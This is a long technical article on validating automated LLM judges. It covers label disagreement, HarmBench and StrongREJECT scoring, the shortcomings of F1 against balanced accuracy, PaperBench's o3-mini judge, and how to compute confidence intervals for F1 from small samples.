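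When two classifiers disagree with the same human label, it is hard to tell whether they share a mistake or the label is wrong. Besides their main classifier, Mazeika and colleagues released a second one for developers to use while tuning their methods. The main classifier disagreed with the human labels on 41 responses and the second on 51. They had 26 of these in common, and chance alone would produce fewer than five. The two classifiers were built on different base models but shared training data, which may explain much of the overlap. The annotators could also have mislabelled some of the 26. Having new annotators relabel the disputed responses without seeing the earlier labels would help to settle this, provided they also relabelled some undisputed ones. Relabelling only the disputed responses could only raise the judge's score.

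### What counts as a positive?

Annotators can follow their instructions perfectly and still answer a different question from the one a reader has in mind. Whereas HarmBench counts even a failed attempt, Souly and colleagues wanted to know how useful a response would be to somebody with harmful aims. Their judge, StrongREJECT, calculates

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 0 or 1, while "specific" and "convincing" are rated from 1 to 5 and rescaled to 0 to 1. A detailed but seriously flawed answer might get 4 for "specific" and 2 for "convincing". These become 0.75 and 0.25, for a score of 0.5, whereas HarmBench would record a full success. Under the judge's instructions, reprinted in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), an answer with no specific helpful information counts as a refusal and scores 0. The judge is also supposed to comment on errors in the response, so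 wrong content lowers the score only if the judge detects it.

If 25 of the 100 positives in the 300-text sample are failed attempts, a strict usefulness standard lowers the true rate from 33.3% to 25%. A judge that applies the attempt standard perfectly would then have a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86 against the strict labels. A perfect judge gets the same F1 when 10% of the labels are random errors, but here the lower score comes entirely from the difference in standards.

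In practice the two standards agreed better than this on average. HarmBench's classifier scored responses 0.013 higher than StrongREJECT's human raters did, on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, and StrongREJECT's own judge scored them 0.012 higher. Counting every response without a refusal phrase as a success gave scores 0.484 higher. HarmBench's rules also exclude vague or very short answers, which probably accounts for much of its advantage over phrase matching. The two judges differed more on responses that people rated above zero, where HarmBench's typical error was 0.239 and StrongREJECT's was 0.196.

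HarmBench uses a stricter standard for requests to reproduce copyrighted text than for other requests. Mazeika and colleagues require the actual text to appear, because a failed attempt at copying is hard to distinguish from original writing in the same style. The attack success rate is much lower for these requests than for the others, partly because of the stricter rule.

Different groups of people may also apply different standards to the same texts. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), Narayanan compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 SummEval summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers weren't answering at random, since their combined ratings were reliable. Both panels would have passed a reliability check, yet the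 experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's scores did.

### Texts with more than one defensible label

Some disagreements between raters remain even when everyone reads carefully. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a single rater could consider several labels reasonable because the text lacks context or the property is vague. Most validation studies still require the rater to choose only one label.

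Making raters choose a single label loses information. An even split over whether a comment is toxic could mean that raters firmly disagree, or that they all find both answers defensible and pick one more or less at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no analysis of forced choices alone can recover which labels raters found acceptable, unless the instructions say what to do when more than one fits. They propose asking raters for a "response set", meaning every label that could reasonably apply.

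Judges also differ in how they resolve such cases. When Guerdan and colleagues had models rate the fluency of summaries, the estimated chance that a model would also accept "fluent" after choosing "not fluent" ranged from 10% to 53%. Two judges that accept the same labels for a text can therefore get different agreement scores because they choose differently between those labels. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. The size of this loss is uncertain because the datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers had to simulate the human response sets under a range of assumptions.

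The simplest suggested remedy for disagreement between annotators is a "maybe" option with a clear rule for using it. The rule matters as much as the option, because annotators can also disagree about when to use it. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, annotators could call a tie, and in 63% of their disagreements one called a tie while the other picked a side. When both annotators picked a side, their average kappa was a respectable 0.68.

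Another approach is to drop the disputed texts. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) set aside examples on which reviewers could not agree, because their correct answers were unclear. That is reasonable for counting clear label errors, but a judge validated this way has been tested only on the easier texts. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators agreed unanimously on only about a quarter of the items. With ratings reduced to two classes, a judge reached an agreement of 0.93 on those items. It did worse as human agreement fell, so the 0.93 does not describe its performance on the other three quarters or so.

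### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Many researchers treat agreement between people as the upper limit on how well an automatic judge can perform. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimated this limit for models by drawing one person's answers at random, comparing them with the combined answers of all annotators, and averaging over 1,000 draws. The paper acknowledges that a model may exceed the estimate.

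Suppose two annotators each get 90% of yes-or-no labels right and make their errors independently. They agree on 82% of texts, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. A perfect judge agrees with either annotator on 90% of texts, and with the majority of three such annotators on 97.2%. A judge can therefore agree with the human labels more often than two annotators agree with each other. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the annotators', its agreement with the reference labels can be at most the accuracy of those labels, but it can be higher if the judge repeats the annotators' mistakes.

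However, a judge that beats the human agreement figure may be no better than a single annotator. If the judge and each annotator are right on 90% of texts, the judge agrees with the majority label on 88%, while two annotators agree with each other on 82%. The judge's figure is higher only because the majority label is more accurate than one annotator's label.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) compares its judge of generated images with the majority label of four annotators and with each annotator separately. The judge's weighted kappa with the majority was 0.729, higher than that between any two annotators. Its kappa with individual annotators ranged from 0.532 to 0.581, slightly above the average of 0.531 between annotators. The second comparison is fairer, and it supports the paper's more modest conclusion that replacing the judge with a fifth person would not make the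 measurement more reliable. *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well models redraw scientific figures, also found that its judge agreed with individual annotators more often than the annotators agreed with each other.

The ceiling argument is more persuasive when people barely agree. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), which is an astronomy pilot, a non-expert and a professional annotation team reached a kappa of only 0.17. Two leading models gave the same label to 67 of 90 items, for a kappa of 0.60. The models may have understood the task better than the people did, or they may have shared a bias, and the human labels are too inconsistent to show which. The plan for the next version is to use fewer categories, state the criteria as conditions that annotators can check, and measure human agreement before scoring any judge.

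## What does an F1 of 0.8 say, and what does it leave out?

An F1 of 0.80 means that the judge made one mistake for every two true positives, since F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The judge in the 300-text example made 40 mistakes and found 80 true positives. Any other judge with the same ratio also scores 0.80, regardless of how its mistakes divide into false positives and false negatives or how many negatives it got right.

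### True negatives

F1 stays at 0.80 if the researcher removes the 180 true negatives from the 300-text sample, even though the judge is then wrong about every remaining negative. It also stays at 0.80 if the researcher instead increases the number of true negatives to 10,000, which makes the judge right about 99.8% of the negatives.

Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, explains why search researchers accepted a measure that ignores correctly rejected items. Nearly all the documents in a large collection are irrelevant, and nobody minds how many of them the system left out. In search, F1 is the number of relevant documents the system returned, divided by the average of the number of documents it returned and the number of relevant documents in the collection. *How important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (2025) uses the same fraction with a weighted average,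 so that either number can count for more. Powers finds F1 reasonable when only one class is of interest and unsuitable in most other settings.

When a classifier is used to count harmful answers, the harmless answers also matter because all the false positives come from them. Twenty false positives among 200 harmless answers is a rate of 10%, so a new batch of 10,000 harmless answers should produce about 1,000 false positives. If the 20 came from 10,020 harmless answers instead, the rate would be 0.2%, and the same batch should produce about 20.

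F1 also depends on which class the researcher calls positive. If the harmless answers are the positives, the running example has 180 true positives and the same 40 mistakes, so F1 is 360/400, or 0.90. Some papers report macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, which is 0.85 here.

### A judge that labels everything positive

A judge that labels every text positive has a recall of 1. Its precision equals the true rate r, since that is the share of all texts that people call positive. Its score is therefore

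F1 = 2 × r × 1 / (r + 1) = 2r / (1 + r).

A judge that labels every text positive, without using the texts at all, has an F1 of 0.50 on the 300-text sample, 0.67 when half the texts are positive, and 0.80 when two thirds are.

Powers encountered this problem in software that labels parts of speech. "Water" is a noun roughly 90% of the time, so a program that always labels it a noun has 100% recall, 90% precision and an F1 of 0.95. Developers were raising their scores by replacing statistical methods with this kind of guess.

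A score of 0.8 means little without a baseline, as van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Dutch Draw*, using the same number as an example. Their baseline is the best expected score among judges that label a random selection of texts positive. If a share r of the texts is truly positive and such a judge labels a share s positive, its expected F1 is 2rs / (r + s). This rises with s, so the best of these judges labels every text positive.

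The baseline can be high even when a paper reports a very good score. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models in second-language teaching, compared judges' decisions with people's on whether answers met given criteria. The best judge had an F1 of 0.942, an accuracy of 91.1% and a kappa of 0.746. These figures imply that roughly three quarters of the labels were positive, so a judge that passed everything would have had an F1 of about 0.87. If unmet criteria were counted as the positive class instead, the best judge's F1 would have been about 0.81. The kappa is good evidence that the judge was not guessing, but the F1 of 0.942 alone would be weak evidence of that.

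### The same F1 with different reported rates

Precision and recall have the same numerator, which cancels when one is divided by the other:

recall / precision = (TP + FP) / (TP + FN) = reported rate / true rate.

A judge therefore overstates the rate on a sample if its recall is higher than its precision, and understates it if its recall is lower. People call 100 of the 300 texts positive. The next table shows the results for three judges on these 300 texts.

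| | Cautious judge | Running example | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 67 | 80 | 100 |
| FP | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| FN | 33 | 20 | 0 |
| TN | 200 | 180 | 150 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| **F1** | **0.80** | **0.80** | **0.80** |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Youden's J | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| **Reported rate** (true rate 33%) | **22%** | **33%** | **50%** |

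The cautious and lenient judges are about as far apart as two judges with this score can be. At an F1 of 0.80, neither precision nor recall can be below 0.67, so the reported rate must be between 0.67 and 1.5 times the sample's true rate. At an F1 of 0.90, it must be between 0.82 and 1.22 times the true rate.

Those limits still allow large errors. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests how well models answer questions about statutes, gives the full confusion matrix for a judge that graded GPT-4o's answers. The judge and people both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%. The judge alone accepted 0.9%, and people alone accepted 10.8%. The F1 is 0.91, yet GPT-4o's accuracy is 62.1% by the judge's grades and 72.0% by people's. The paper suggests that the judge is stricter, for instance with answers that are factually consistent but underspecified.

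F1 alone does not show even the direction of such an error. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends using false-accept and false-reject rates, measured against gold labels, to find it.

### The same judge with different F1 scores

The recall/precision identity describes a single sample. To work out what the same judge would do on texts with another true rate, take N texts, of which rN are positive. The judge flags recall × rN of the positives and (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)N of the negatives. Adding these and dividing by N gives the equation from the earlier comparison of two systems, with 1 − specificity in place of the false positive rate:

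reported rate = recall × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r).

If r is the true rate, precision is recall × r / reported rate, and F1 is 2 × recall × r / (r + reported rate). The table keeps recall at 0.80 and specificity at 0.90 and changes only r.

| True rate | Reported rate | Precision | F1 | F1 if everything is labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73.0% | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 45.0% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
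| 33% | 33.3% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 17.0% | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 2% | 11.4% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

If the judge that scored 0.80 on the 300 texts is run on 10,000 texts, of which 200 (2%) are positive, it would flag 160 of the positives and 980 of the 9,800 negatives. That is 11.4% of the texts, nearly six times the true rate.

The judge in the running example gets the positive rate right only because a third of the texts are positive, which is the one rate at which its false positives and false negatives cancel. It overestimates lower rates and underestimates higher ones. If more than about 78% of the texts are positive, its F1 is lower than that of a judge that labels every text positive, even though such a judge can't tell the classes apart.

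*Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives an equivalent formula for F1 at any true rate of positives. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) recommends plotting F1 over a range of true rates instead of reporting a single score. One of its hypothetical classifiers has a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.001. Its precision is 0.86 if 1% of cases are positive, 0.38 if 0.1% are, and 0.06 if 0.01% are.

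They also advise against resampling a test set to match the true rate expected in use, because discarding positives to make them rarer makes the recall estimate less certain. It is better to measure recall and the false positive rate as accurately as possible, then use the formula to calculate precision for any true rate of interest.

These calculations assume that recall and specificity stay constant when the true rate changes, but they may not. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) considers a case where recall falls and specificity rises as positives become rarer, and F1 still falls.

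### The case for Youden's J

Collot and colleagues looked for a single score to use when choosing a judge to compare systems. They wanted a score that doesn't change with the share of positives in the validation sample, doesn't depend on which class is called positive, and reflects performance on both classes. F1 meets none of these criteria. Macro-F1 treats the classes alike but still changes with the share of positives, as do accuracy and kappa.

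Youden's J passes because recall is calculated only from the positives and specificity only from the negatives. J is also the fraction of a real difference between two systems that remains after the judge's errors, as in the earlier comparison.

Collot and colleagues prefer to report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. It equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. The running example has a balanced accuracy of 0.85, and a judge that labels everything positive gets 0.50 at any true rate.

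A balanced accuracy just above 50% is therefore poor. *RubricEval* (2026), a test of judges on individual rubric items, reports balanced accuracy alongside macro-F1 because its classes are imbalanced. On its hard cases, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 55.97%, which is a J of 0.12. With such a judge, a real difference of ten points between two systems would appear as about 1.2 points.

Collot and colleagues' main example uses a private set of 1,000 labelled texts, of which 8.3% are safety violations.

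| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| TP | 63 | 47 |
| FP | 133 | 69 |
| FN | 20 | 36 |
| TN | 784 | 848 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Recall | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Reported rate (true rate 8.3%) | 19.6% | 11.6% |

B scores higher on F1, macro-F1 and accuracy, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, and Collot and colleagues consider A the right choice. B's lead on F1 depends on the class balance. If half the texts were violations and the error rates stayed the same, A would have an F1 of 0.80 and B would have 0.69. A overtakes B when about 11% of the texts are violations. Brabec and colleagues warn about this kind of reversal and note that researchers could exploit it by choosing a class balance that favours their own classifier.

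However, B is better for estimating how common violations are, because its figure of 11.6% is much closer to the true 8.3%.

Even for comparing systems, A is only slightly better than B. It preserves 61% of a real difference, against 49% for B, but it also flags more texts, so its reported rate varies more between random batches. This variation is proportional to √(q(1 − q)), where q is the reported rate. Dividing J, the fraction of the difference preserved, by that quantity gives 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B, so they need almost the same number of texts to detect a given difference.

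In the paper's second example, this calculation reverses the recommendation based on balanced accuracy. The sample is 20% positive. One judge has a recall of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.975, while the other has a recall of 0.20 and no false positives. The first has slightly higher balanced accuracy, at 0.61 compared with 0.60. But dividing J by the variation gives 0.88 for the first and 1.02 for the second, so the second needs about a quarter fewer texts to detect a small difference.

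The paper's simulation includes random variation. Each of its 100,000 scenarios had three judges, whose recall and false positive rate were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and five systems with true rates between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one that ordered the most pairs of systems correctly. The simulation then used each measure to choose a judge, based on scores from a separate simulated validation sample.

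| Measure used to choose | Chose the best judge | Average loss in pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

The set-up favours balanced accuracy. Every judge makes errors at the same rates on all five systems, which is when J is the right scaling factor. About half the judges are also worse than guessing, because their false positive rate is higher than their recall. Such a judge can still get a high F1 by labelling nearly everything positive, while its balanced accuracy is below 0.5. Researchers rarely have to choose among judges this bad, so F1's disadvantage is probably smaller in practice.

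The size of the gap is also uncertain because the main text and appendix report different sample sizes for the same results. The main text gives 200 texts per system and 800 labelled texts for scoring the judges, while the appendix gives 2,000 of each. In an appendix chart that varies the number of texts per system, balanced accuracy beat F1 and macro-F1 at every number tested, but typically by only 2 to 5 points, according to the caption. When the share of positives in the validation sample varied, balanced accuracy was best or tied for best at choosing the judge. Its average loss was the smallest both when positives made up around half the sample and when they made up less than 5% of it.

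### When balanced accuracy misleads

Balanced accuracy can be high even when most of the texts a judge flags are false alarms. Suppose a judge with a recall and a specificity of 0.95 is used on 10,000 texts, of which 1% are positive. It flags 95 of the 100 positives and 495 of the 9,900 negatives, so its reported rate is 5.9%. Its balanced accuracy is 0.95, but its precision is 0.16, or about five false alarms for every real case. Its F1 is 0.28, which is at least low enough to show that there is a problem.

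Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision, and recommend checking the confusion matrix too. Brabec and colleagues have a similar objection to the area under the ROC curve, which combines recall and the false positive rate over all thresholds. When positives are rare, thresholds that produce far too many false positives for practical use can dominate the result. They prefer measures that include precision, as long as researchers also report the share of positives.

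F1 is therefore a reasonable choice for finding rare items, such as violations for a person to review. Weighting precision and recall equally still needs a justification, because a missed violation may do much more harm than a false alarm. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) looks for the best compromise between ranking classifiers by precision and ranking them by recall. F1 is optimal in some idealised cases, but it is "rarely" the best, according to the paper's full title.

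None of these scores is enough to determine a rate. Recall, specificity and the sample's true rate together determine all the other measures, and readers can calculate all three from the four counts in the confusion matrix.

### How PaperBench used an F1 of 0.83

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, relies on a judge whose F1 is in this range. It tests whether AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code, can reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Detailed rubrics divide the work into 8,316 requirements, each of which an attempt either passes or fails. Grading one attempt by hand can take an expert tens of hours, so the judge is a prompted model, o3-mini. An agent's score is the weighted share of requirements that the judge marks as passed, so it is a kind of reported rate.

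To validate the judge, the team hand-graded partial replications of five papers, some started from scratch and others from the original authors' code. With o3-mini, the judge had an F1 of 0.83, which the team took as a sign that it is "a reasonable stand-in for a human judge". The larger model o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper, compared with $66 for o3-mini.

The 0.83 is an average of scores computed separately for each paper. The section describing the check doesn't give the number of graded requirements or the share that people passed, but the paper does report a precision and F1 of 0.49 for a judge that answered at random. If "passed" is the positive class, a random judge's precision equals the share of requirements that people passed. That share would then be about half, and a judge that passed everything would have an F1 of about 0.66.

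The scores may instead be averages over both classes. A judge that guessed at random would then score about 0.49 at any true pass rate between roughly 35% and 65%, and one that passed everything would score no more than about 0.4. On either reading, the judge did much better than these baselines.

The judge's average precision and recall were also both 0.83. If "passed" is the positive class, equal precision and recall suggest that the judge passed about as many requirements as people did. This is only a rough indication, because the averages could match even if the judge was too lenient on one paper and too strict on another.

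The judge's accuracy also varied by type of requirement. A code-development requirement is met if the agent wrote the right code, an execution requirement if the code ran, and a result-match requirement if the results agree with the paper. The table compares the judge's F1 on each type with the scores it gave three agents.

| Requirement type | Judge's F1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
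| Code development | 0.72 | 35.4% | 19.5% | 7.7% |
| Execution | 0.82 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Result match | 0.94 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The agents earned most of their credit for code development, where the judge was least accurate. Starace and colleagues consider an F1 of 0.72 acceptable for tracking progress on these requirements, but judges with very different error rates can have that F1. If half the hand-graded requirements were positive, recall and specificity could both have been 0.72. Such a judge would pass 28% of the requirements for an agent that had met none of them.

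The judge cannot have been that lenient with the agents' attempts, because it gave GPT-4o only 7.7%. Ignoring the weights, its false positive rate on those attempts was at most about 8%. If the rate was the same in the hand-graded check, an F1 of 0.72 implies a recall of only about 0.61. The judge would then give 34% to an agent that had met half the requirements, close to the 35.4% it gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

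Alternatively, the agents' attempts may have been easier to grade than the hand-graded replications, because most of the models often stopped early and missing code is easy to recognise. In that case, Claude's 35.4% could be about right. The judge's F1 does not help to decide between these explanations, but measuring its recall and specificity on a few of the agents' attempts would.

A chart in the paper's appendix compares the judge's overall score with the human score, but only for one attempt. The instructions for Inspect Evals' *PaperBench*, the UK government's version of the benchmark, still use o3-mini as the judge in their examples. They also tell users to grade all models with the same judge, which prevents differences between judges from affecting a comparison but does not correct the scores.

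## How precise is an F1 measured on a few hundred texts?

An F1 of 0.80 on 300 randomly chosen texts is an estimate of the judge's F1 on the whole pool they came from. Another random 300 would give a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true F1. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, searched informally for psychology papers that reported such scores for language models and found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

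### The standard error of F1

The textbook formula for the uncertainty of a proportion doesn't apply directly to F1, because its numerator and denominator both vary from sample to sample. The usual alternative is the delta method, which estimates the uncertainty from how much a small change in each count would change F1 and how the counts vary randomly. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the derivatives. The table restates them as the effect of a single text, where D = 2TP + FP + FN is the denominator of F1.

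| Kind of text | Effect on F1 | In the 300-text example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | +2(1 − F1) / D | +0.002 |
| False positive or false negative | −F1 / D | −0.004 |
| True negative | 0 | 0 |

These effects add up to zero over the sample (80 × 0.002 − 40 × 0.004), so the variance of F1 is approximately the sum of their squares:

variance = [TP × 4(1 − F1)² + (FP + FN) × F1²] / D².

By the definition of F1, TP is F1 × D / 2 and FP + FN is (1 − F1) × D. Substituting these gives

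variance = F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN).

In the running example, the variance is 0.80 × 0.20 × 1.20 / 200 = 0.00096. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.031. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the F1, from 0.74 to 0.86.

F1's denominator is the number of texts people label positive plus the number the judge labels positive. It doesn't include true negatives, so a sample with few positives gives an imprecise F1 however many negatives people have labelled. If only 30 of the 300 texts are positive and the judge still has precision and recall of 0.80, the denominator falls from 200 to 60 and the interval widens to 0.69–0.91.

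The next table uses the formula to plan a sample for a judge whose precision and recall are both about 0.80. The last three columns give the number of randomly chosen texts that people would have to label.

| Margin on each side | Positives needed | Texts if 33% are positive | Texts if 10% are positive | Texts if 2% are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 37 | 111 | 370 | 1,850 |
| 0.05 | 148 | 444 | 1,480 | 7,400 |
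| 0.03 | 410 | 1,230 | 4,100 | 20,500 |

Recall and precision are less certain than F1 on the same sample. According to Anglin's sample-size table, researchers need about 245 positives to measure a recall of 0.80 to within 0.05, compared with 148 for F1. In the running example, recall is calculated from 100 texts, and its interval is about 0.71 to 0.87. This uncertainty matters when correcting a reported rate, because the correction uses recall and specificity, not F1.

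The formula also assumes a simple random sample. If the researcher drew flagged and unflagged texts at different rates, they have to multiply each text's effect by its weight. In the earlier pool of 10,000 texts, the 400 labelled texts gave a weighted F1 of 0.77, with an interval of about 0.69 to 0.86. More than four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the missed positives, and the sample contained only six of them.

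Some researchers instead fix the number of human-labelled positives and negatives, which removes one source of random variation and makes the formula's intervals too wide. Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, simulated samples of 150 cases with exactly 60 positives, a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. The usual interval was 0.162 wide on average and contained the true F1 in 99.3% of samples. An interval based on the exact distribution of the counts was 0.120 wide and contained the true F1 in 94.3%. In the running example, where precision and recall are equal, fixing the number of positives would reduce the margin only from 0.061 to 0.058.

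### When the sample is small

The delta-method interval extends equally far above and below the observed F1, although F1 can't exceed 1. The method also calculates the standard error from the observed F1, so a judge that scores high by luck gets a narrow interval. A judge that makes no mistakes on a small sample gets an interval of zero width at 1.00.

Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, measured how much this matters by simulating a million samples for each combination of sample size and judge. The table shows their results for a judge with precision and recall of 0.80 when half the texts are positive. Coverage is the share of samples whose interval contained the true F1, and it should be 0.95.

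| Texts | Delta method | Wilson method | Clopper–Pearson method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.905 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| 50 | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.968 |
| 100 | 0.941 | 0.949 | 0.963 |
| 500 | 0.948 | 0.950 | 0.957 |

With 25 texts, 23% of the delta-method intervals also extended below 0 or above 1. The Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

The Wilson method in the table works because TP / (TP + FP + FN) is an ordinary proportion. Researchers can calculate a standard Wilson interval for it, which pulls the estimate slightly towards one half, and convert each end p into an F1 with 2p / (1 + p). In the running example, the proportion is 80/120, its interval is 0.578 to 0.745, and the F1 interval is 0.73 to 0.85.

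Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval instead. It starts by assuming that every division of the texts among the four cells of the confusion matrix is equally likely, which amounts to adding one text to each cell. The counts in the running example become 81, 21, 21 and 181. A computer then draws thousands of sets of true proportions consistent with these counts, calculates F1 for each, and reports the middle 95% of the F1 values.

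| Method | 100 positives in 300 | 30 positives in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method | 0.74 to 0.86 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| Wilson | 0.73 to 0.85 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Bayesian | 0.73 to 0.85 | 0.65 to 0.88 |

The choice of method hardly matters with 100 positives, but with 30, the delta method puts both ends of the range two to four points higher than the other two methods do.

Many researchers use the bootstrap because it needs no formula. They draw 300 texts with replacement from their own 300, recalculate F1, repeat this thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the results. But resampling can't produce a kind of error that the sample lacks. Suppose a judge's true recall is 0.95 and the sample has 10 positives. The judge will find all 10 in about 60% of samples (0.95¹⁰), and every resample will then show a recall of 1.00. In Anglin's simulation of this case, the bootstrap interval for recall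 contained the true value only 38.1% of the time.

Anglin's remedy is to add one pseudo-text to each cell before resampling, much like the Bayesian method. The F1 simulations covered 36 combinations of precision and recall, from 0.50 to 0.95, with 10% of texts positive and between 30 and 500 texts per sample. The ordinary bootstrap's coverage rarely reached 0.90 with 100 texts or fewer, and was often still below 0.95 with 100 to 300. With the pseudo-texts, coverage was almost always about 0.95. But adding more pseudo-texts can reduce coverage. In the tests on simple proportions such as recall, adding two successes and two failures instead of one of each sometimes cut it to as little as 0.25 when the true value was high and the sample size was below 50.

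In simulations with samples of 3 to 100 texts, Bowyer and colleagues also found that ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely, while their Bayesian intervals contained it about as often as intended. However, they drew the true proportions from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which guarantees the right coverage on average. Anglin's results are stronger evidence for adding one text per cell because they hold for fixed values of precision and recall.

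### Many texts from one prompt

All of these methods treat the texts as independent, but validation samples often contain several responses to the same prompt, and a judge that misreads one may misread the others for the same reason. In the running example, four unrelated false positives add 4 × 0.004² = 0.000064 to the variance of F1. If the four always occur together, they act as a single error that shifts F1 by 0.016, and they add 0.016² = 0.000256, four times as much.

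To allow for this, researchers add up the effects of all texts from one prompt before squaring them, which gives a clustered standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for average scores on three tests of language models. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 times as large on the reading test RACE-H. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases of the same question similarly, by resampling whole questions.

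For planning, a simpler approximation multiplies the variance by the design effect,

1 + ρ × (B − 1),

where B is the number of texts per prompt and ρ is the correlation between texts from the same prompt. If the 300 texts are ten responses to each of 30 prompts and ρ is 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large and the interval for F1 becomes 0.72 to 0.88. It is therefore better to label a few responses to many prompts. In Anglin's example, 400 texts in groups of 10 measure a score of 0.90 to within 0.043, while the same number in groups of 50 measure it only to within 0.093.

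Intervals that ignore the groups can miss the true score far too often. Anglin simulated samples of 5 to 50 people who had each written about 30 texts, with a true score of 0.90 and a correlation of about 0.1. Intervals that treated the texts as independent contained the true score only about 65% of the time. For F1, Anglin recommends resampling people first and then texts within each person, again with pseudo-texts. With 20 people, this method's intervals for a simple proportion contained the true value 94.7% of the time, compared with 91.7% for resampling people and keeping all their texts.

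Whether the researcher needs this correction depends on what the score is supposed to describe. If the judge will only label one fixed pool, and the sample is a simple random draw from it, ordinary intervals are adequate. They covered the true value about 95% of the time in Anglin's simulations of this case. If the score is supposed to hold for new prompts, the number of prompts limits its precision. Running a prompted judge five times on the same 300 texts doesn't get around this limit, because it produces 1,500 labels but no new texts.

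### Scores for separate categories

Papers often report an F1 for each type of harm or each topic. *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* (Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with 100 cases in three categories. The smallest category has seven cases. The classifier found two of them and wrongly assigned four other cases to the category. Its F1 for this category is 0.31, with a confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.65 by the Wilson method.

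Macro-F1, the average over categories, is also subject to this uncertainty because it gives each category the same weight. In the example, macro-F1 is 0.69 with an interval of 0.56 to 0.82. Takahashi and colleagues also simulated samples of 25 cases in which two of the three categories each made up 10% of cases, or 2.5 cases on average. Their delta-method intervals for macro-F1 contained the true value in only 79% of these samples, compared with 91% of samples of 100 cases and 94% of samples of 500.

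Chance differences in F1 between categories can look like real ones. Suppose the 100 positives in the running example are split evenly among ten types of harm, and the judge's true F1 is 0.80 on every type. With only 10 positives per type, the standard error of each F1 is about 0.10, and the highest and lowest of the ten scores will typically differ by about 0.3. A paper could easily describe such a judge as strong on one type of harm and weak on another.

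### Comparing two judges on the same texts

Suppose a second judge, B, labels the same 300 texts as judge A from the running example. B correctly labels 14 texts that A got wrong (nine missed positives and five false positives) and mislabels four that A got right (two of each class). B's F1 is 174/204, or 0.85, compared with A's 0.80.

If the two scores came from separate samples, their variances would add, and the interval for the difference of 0.05 would be −0.03 to 0.13. But the judges gave the same label to 282 texts, so most of the sampling error affected both scores. A paired comparison subtracts each text's effect on A's score from its effect on B's before computing the variance. The interval is then 0.01 to 0.10, so B is probably better. Without pairing, the researcher would need about 3.4 times as many texts for the same precision. Miller recommends paired differences for comparing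 language models for the same reason, and calls the gain in precision "free".

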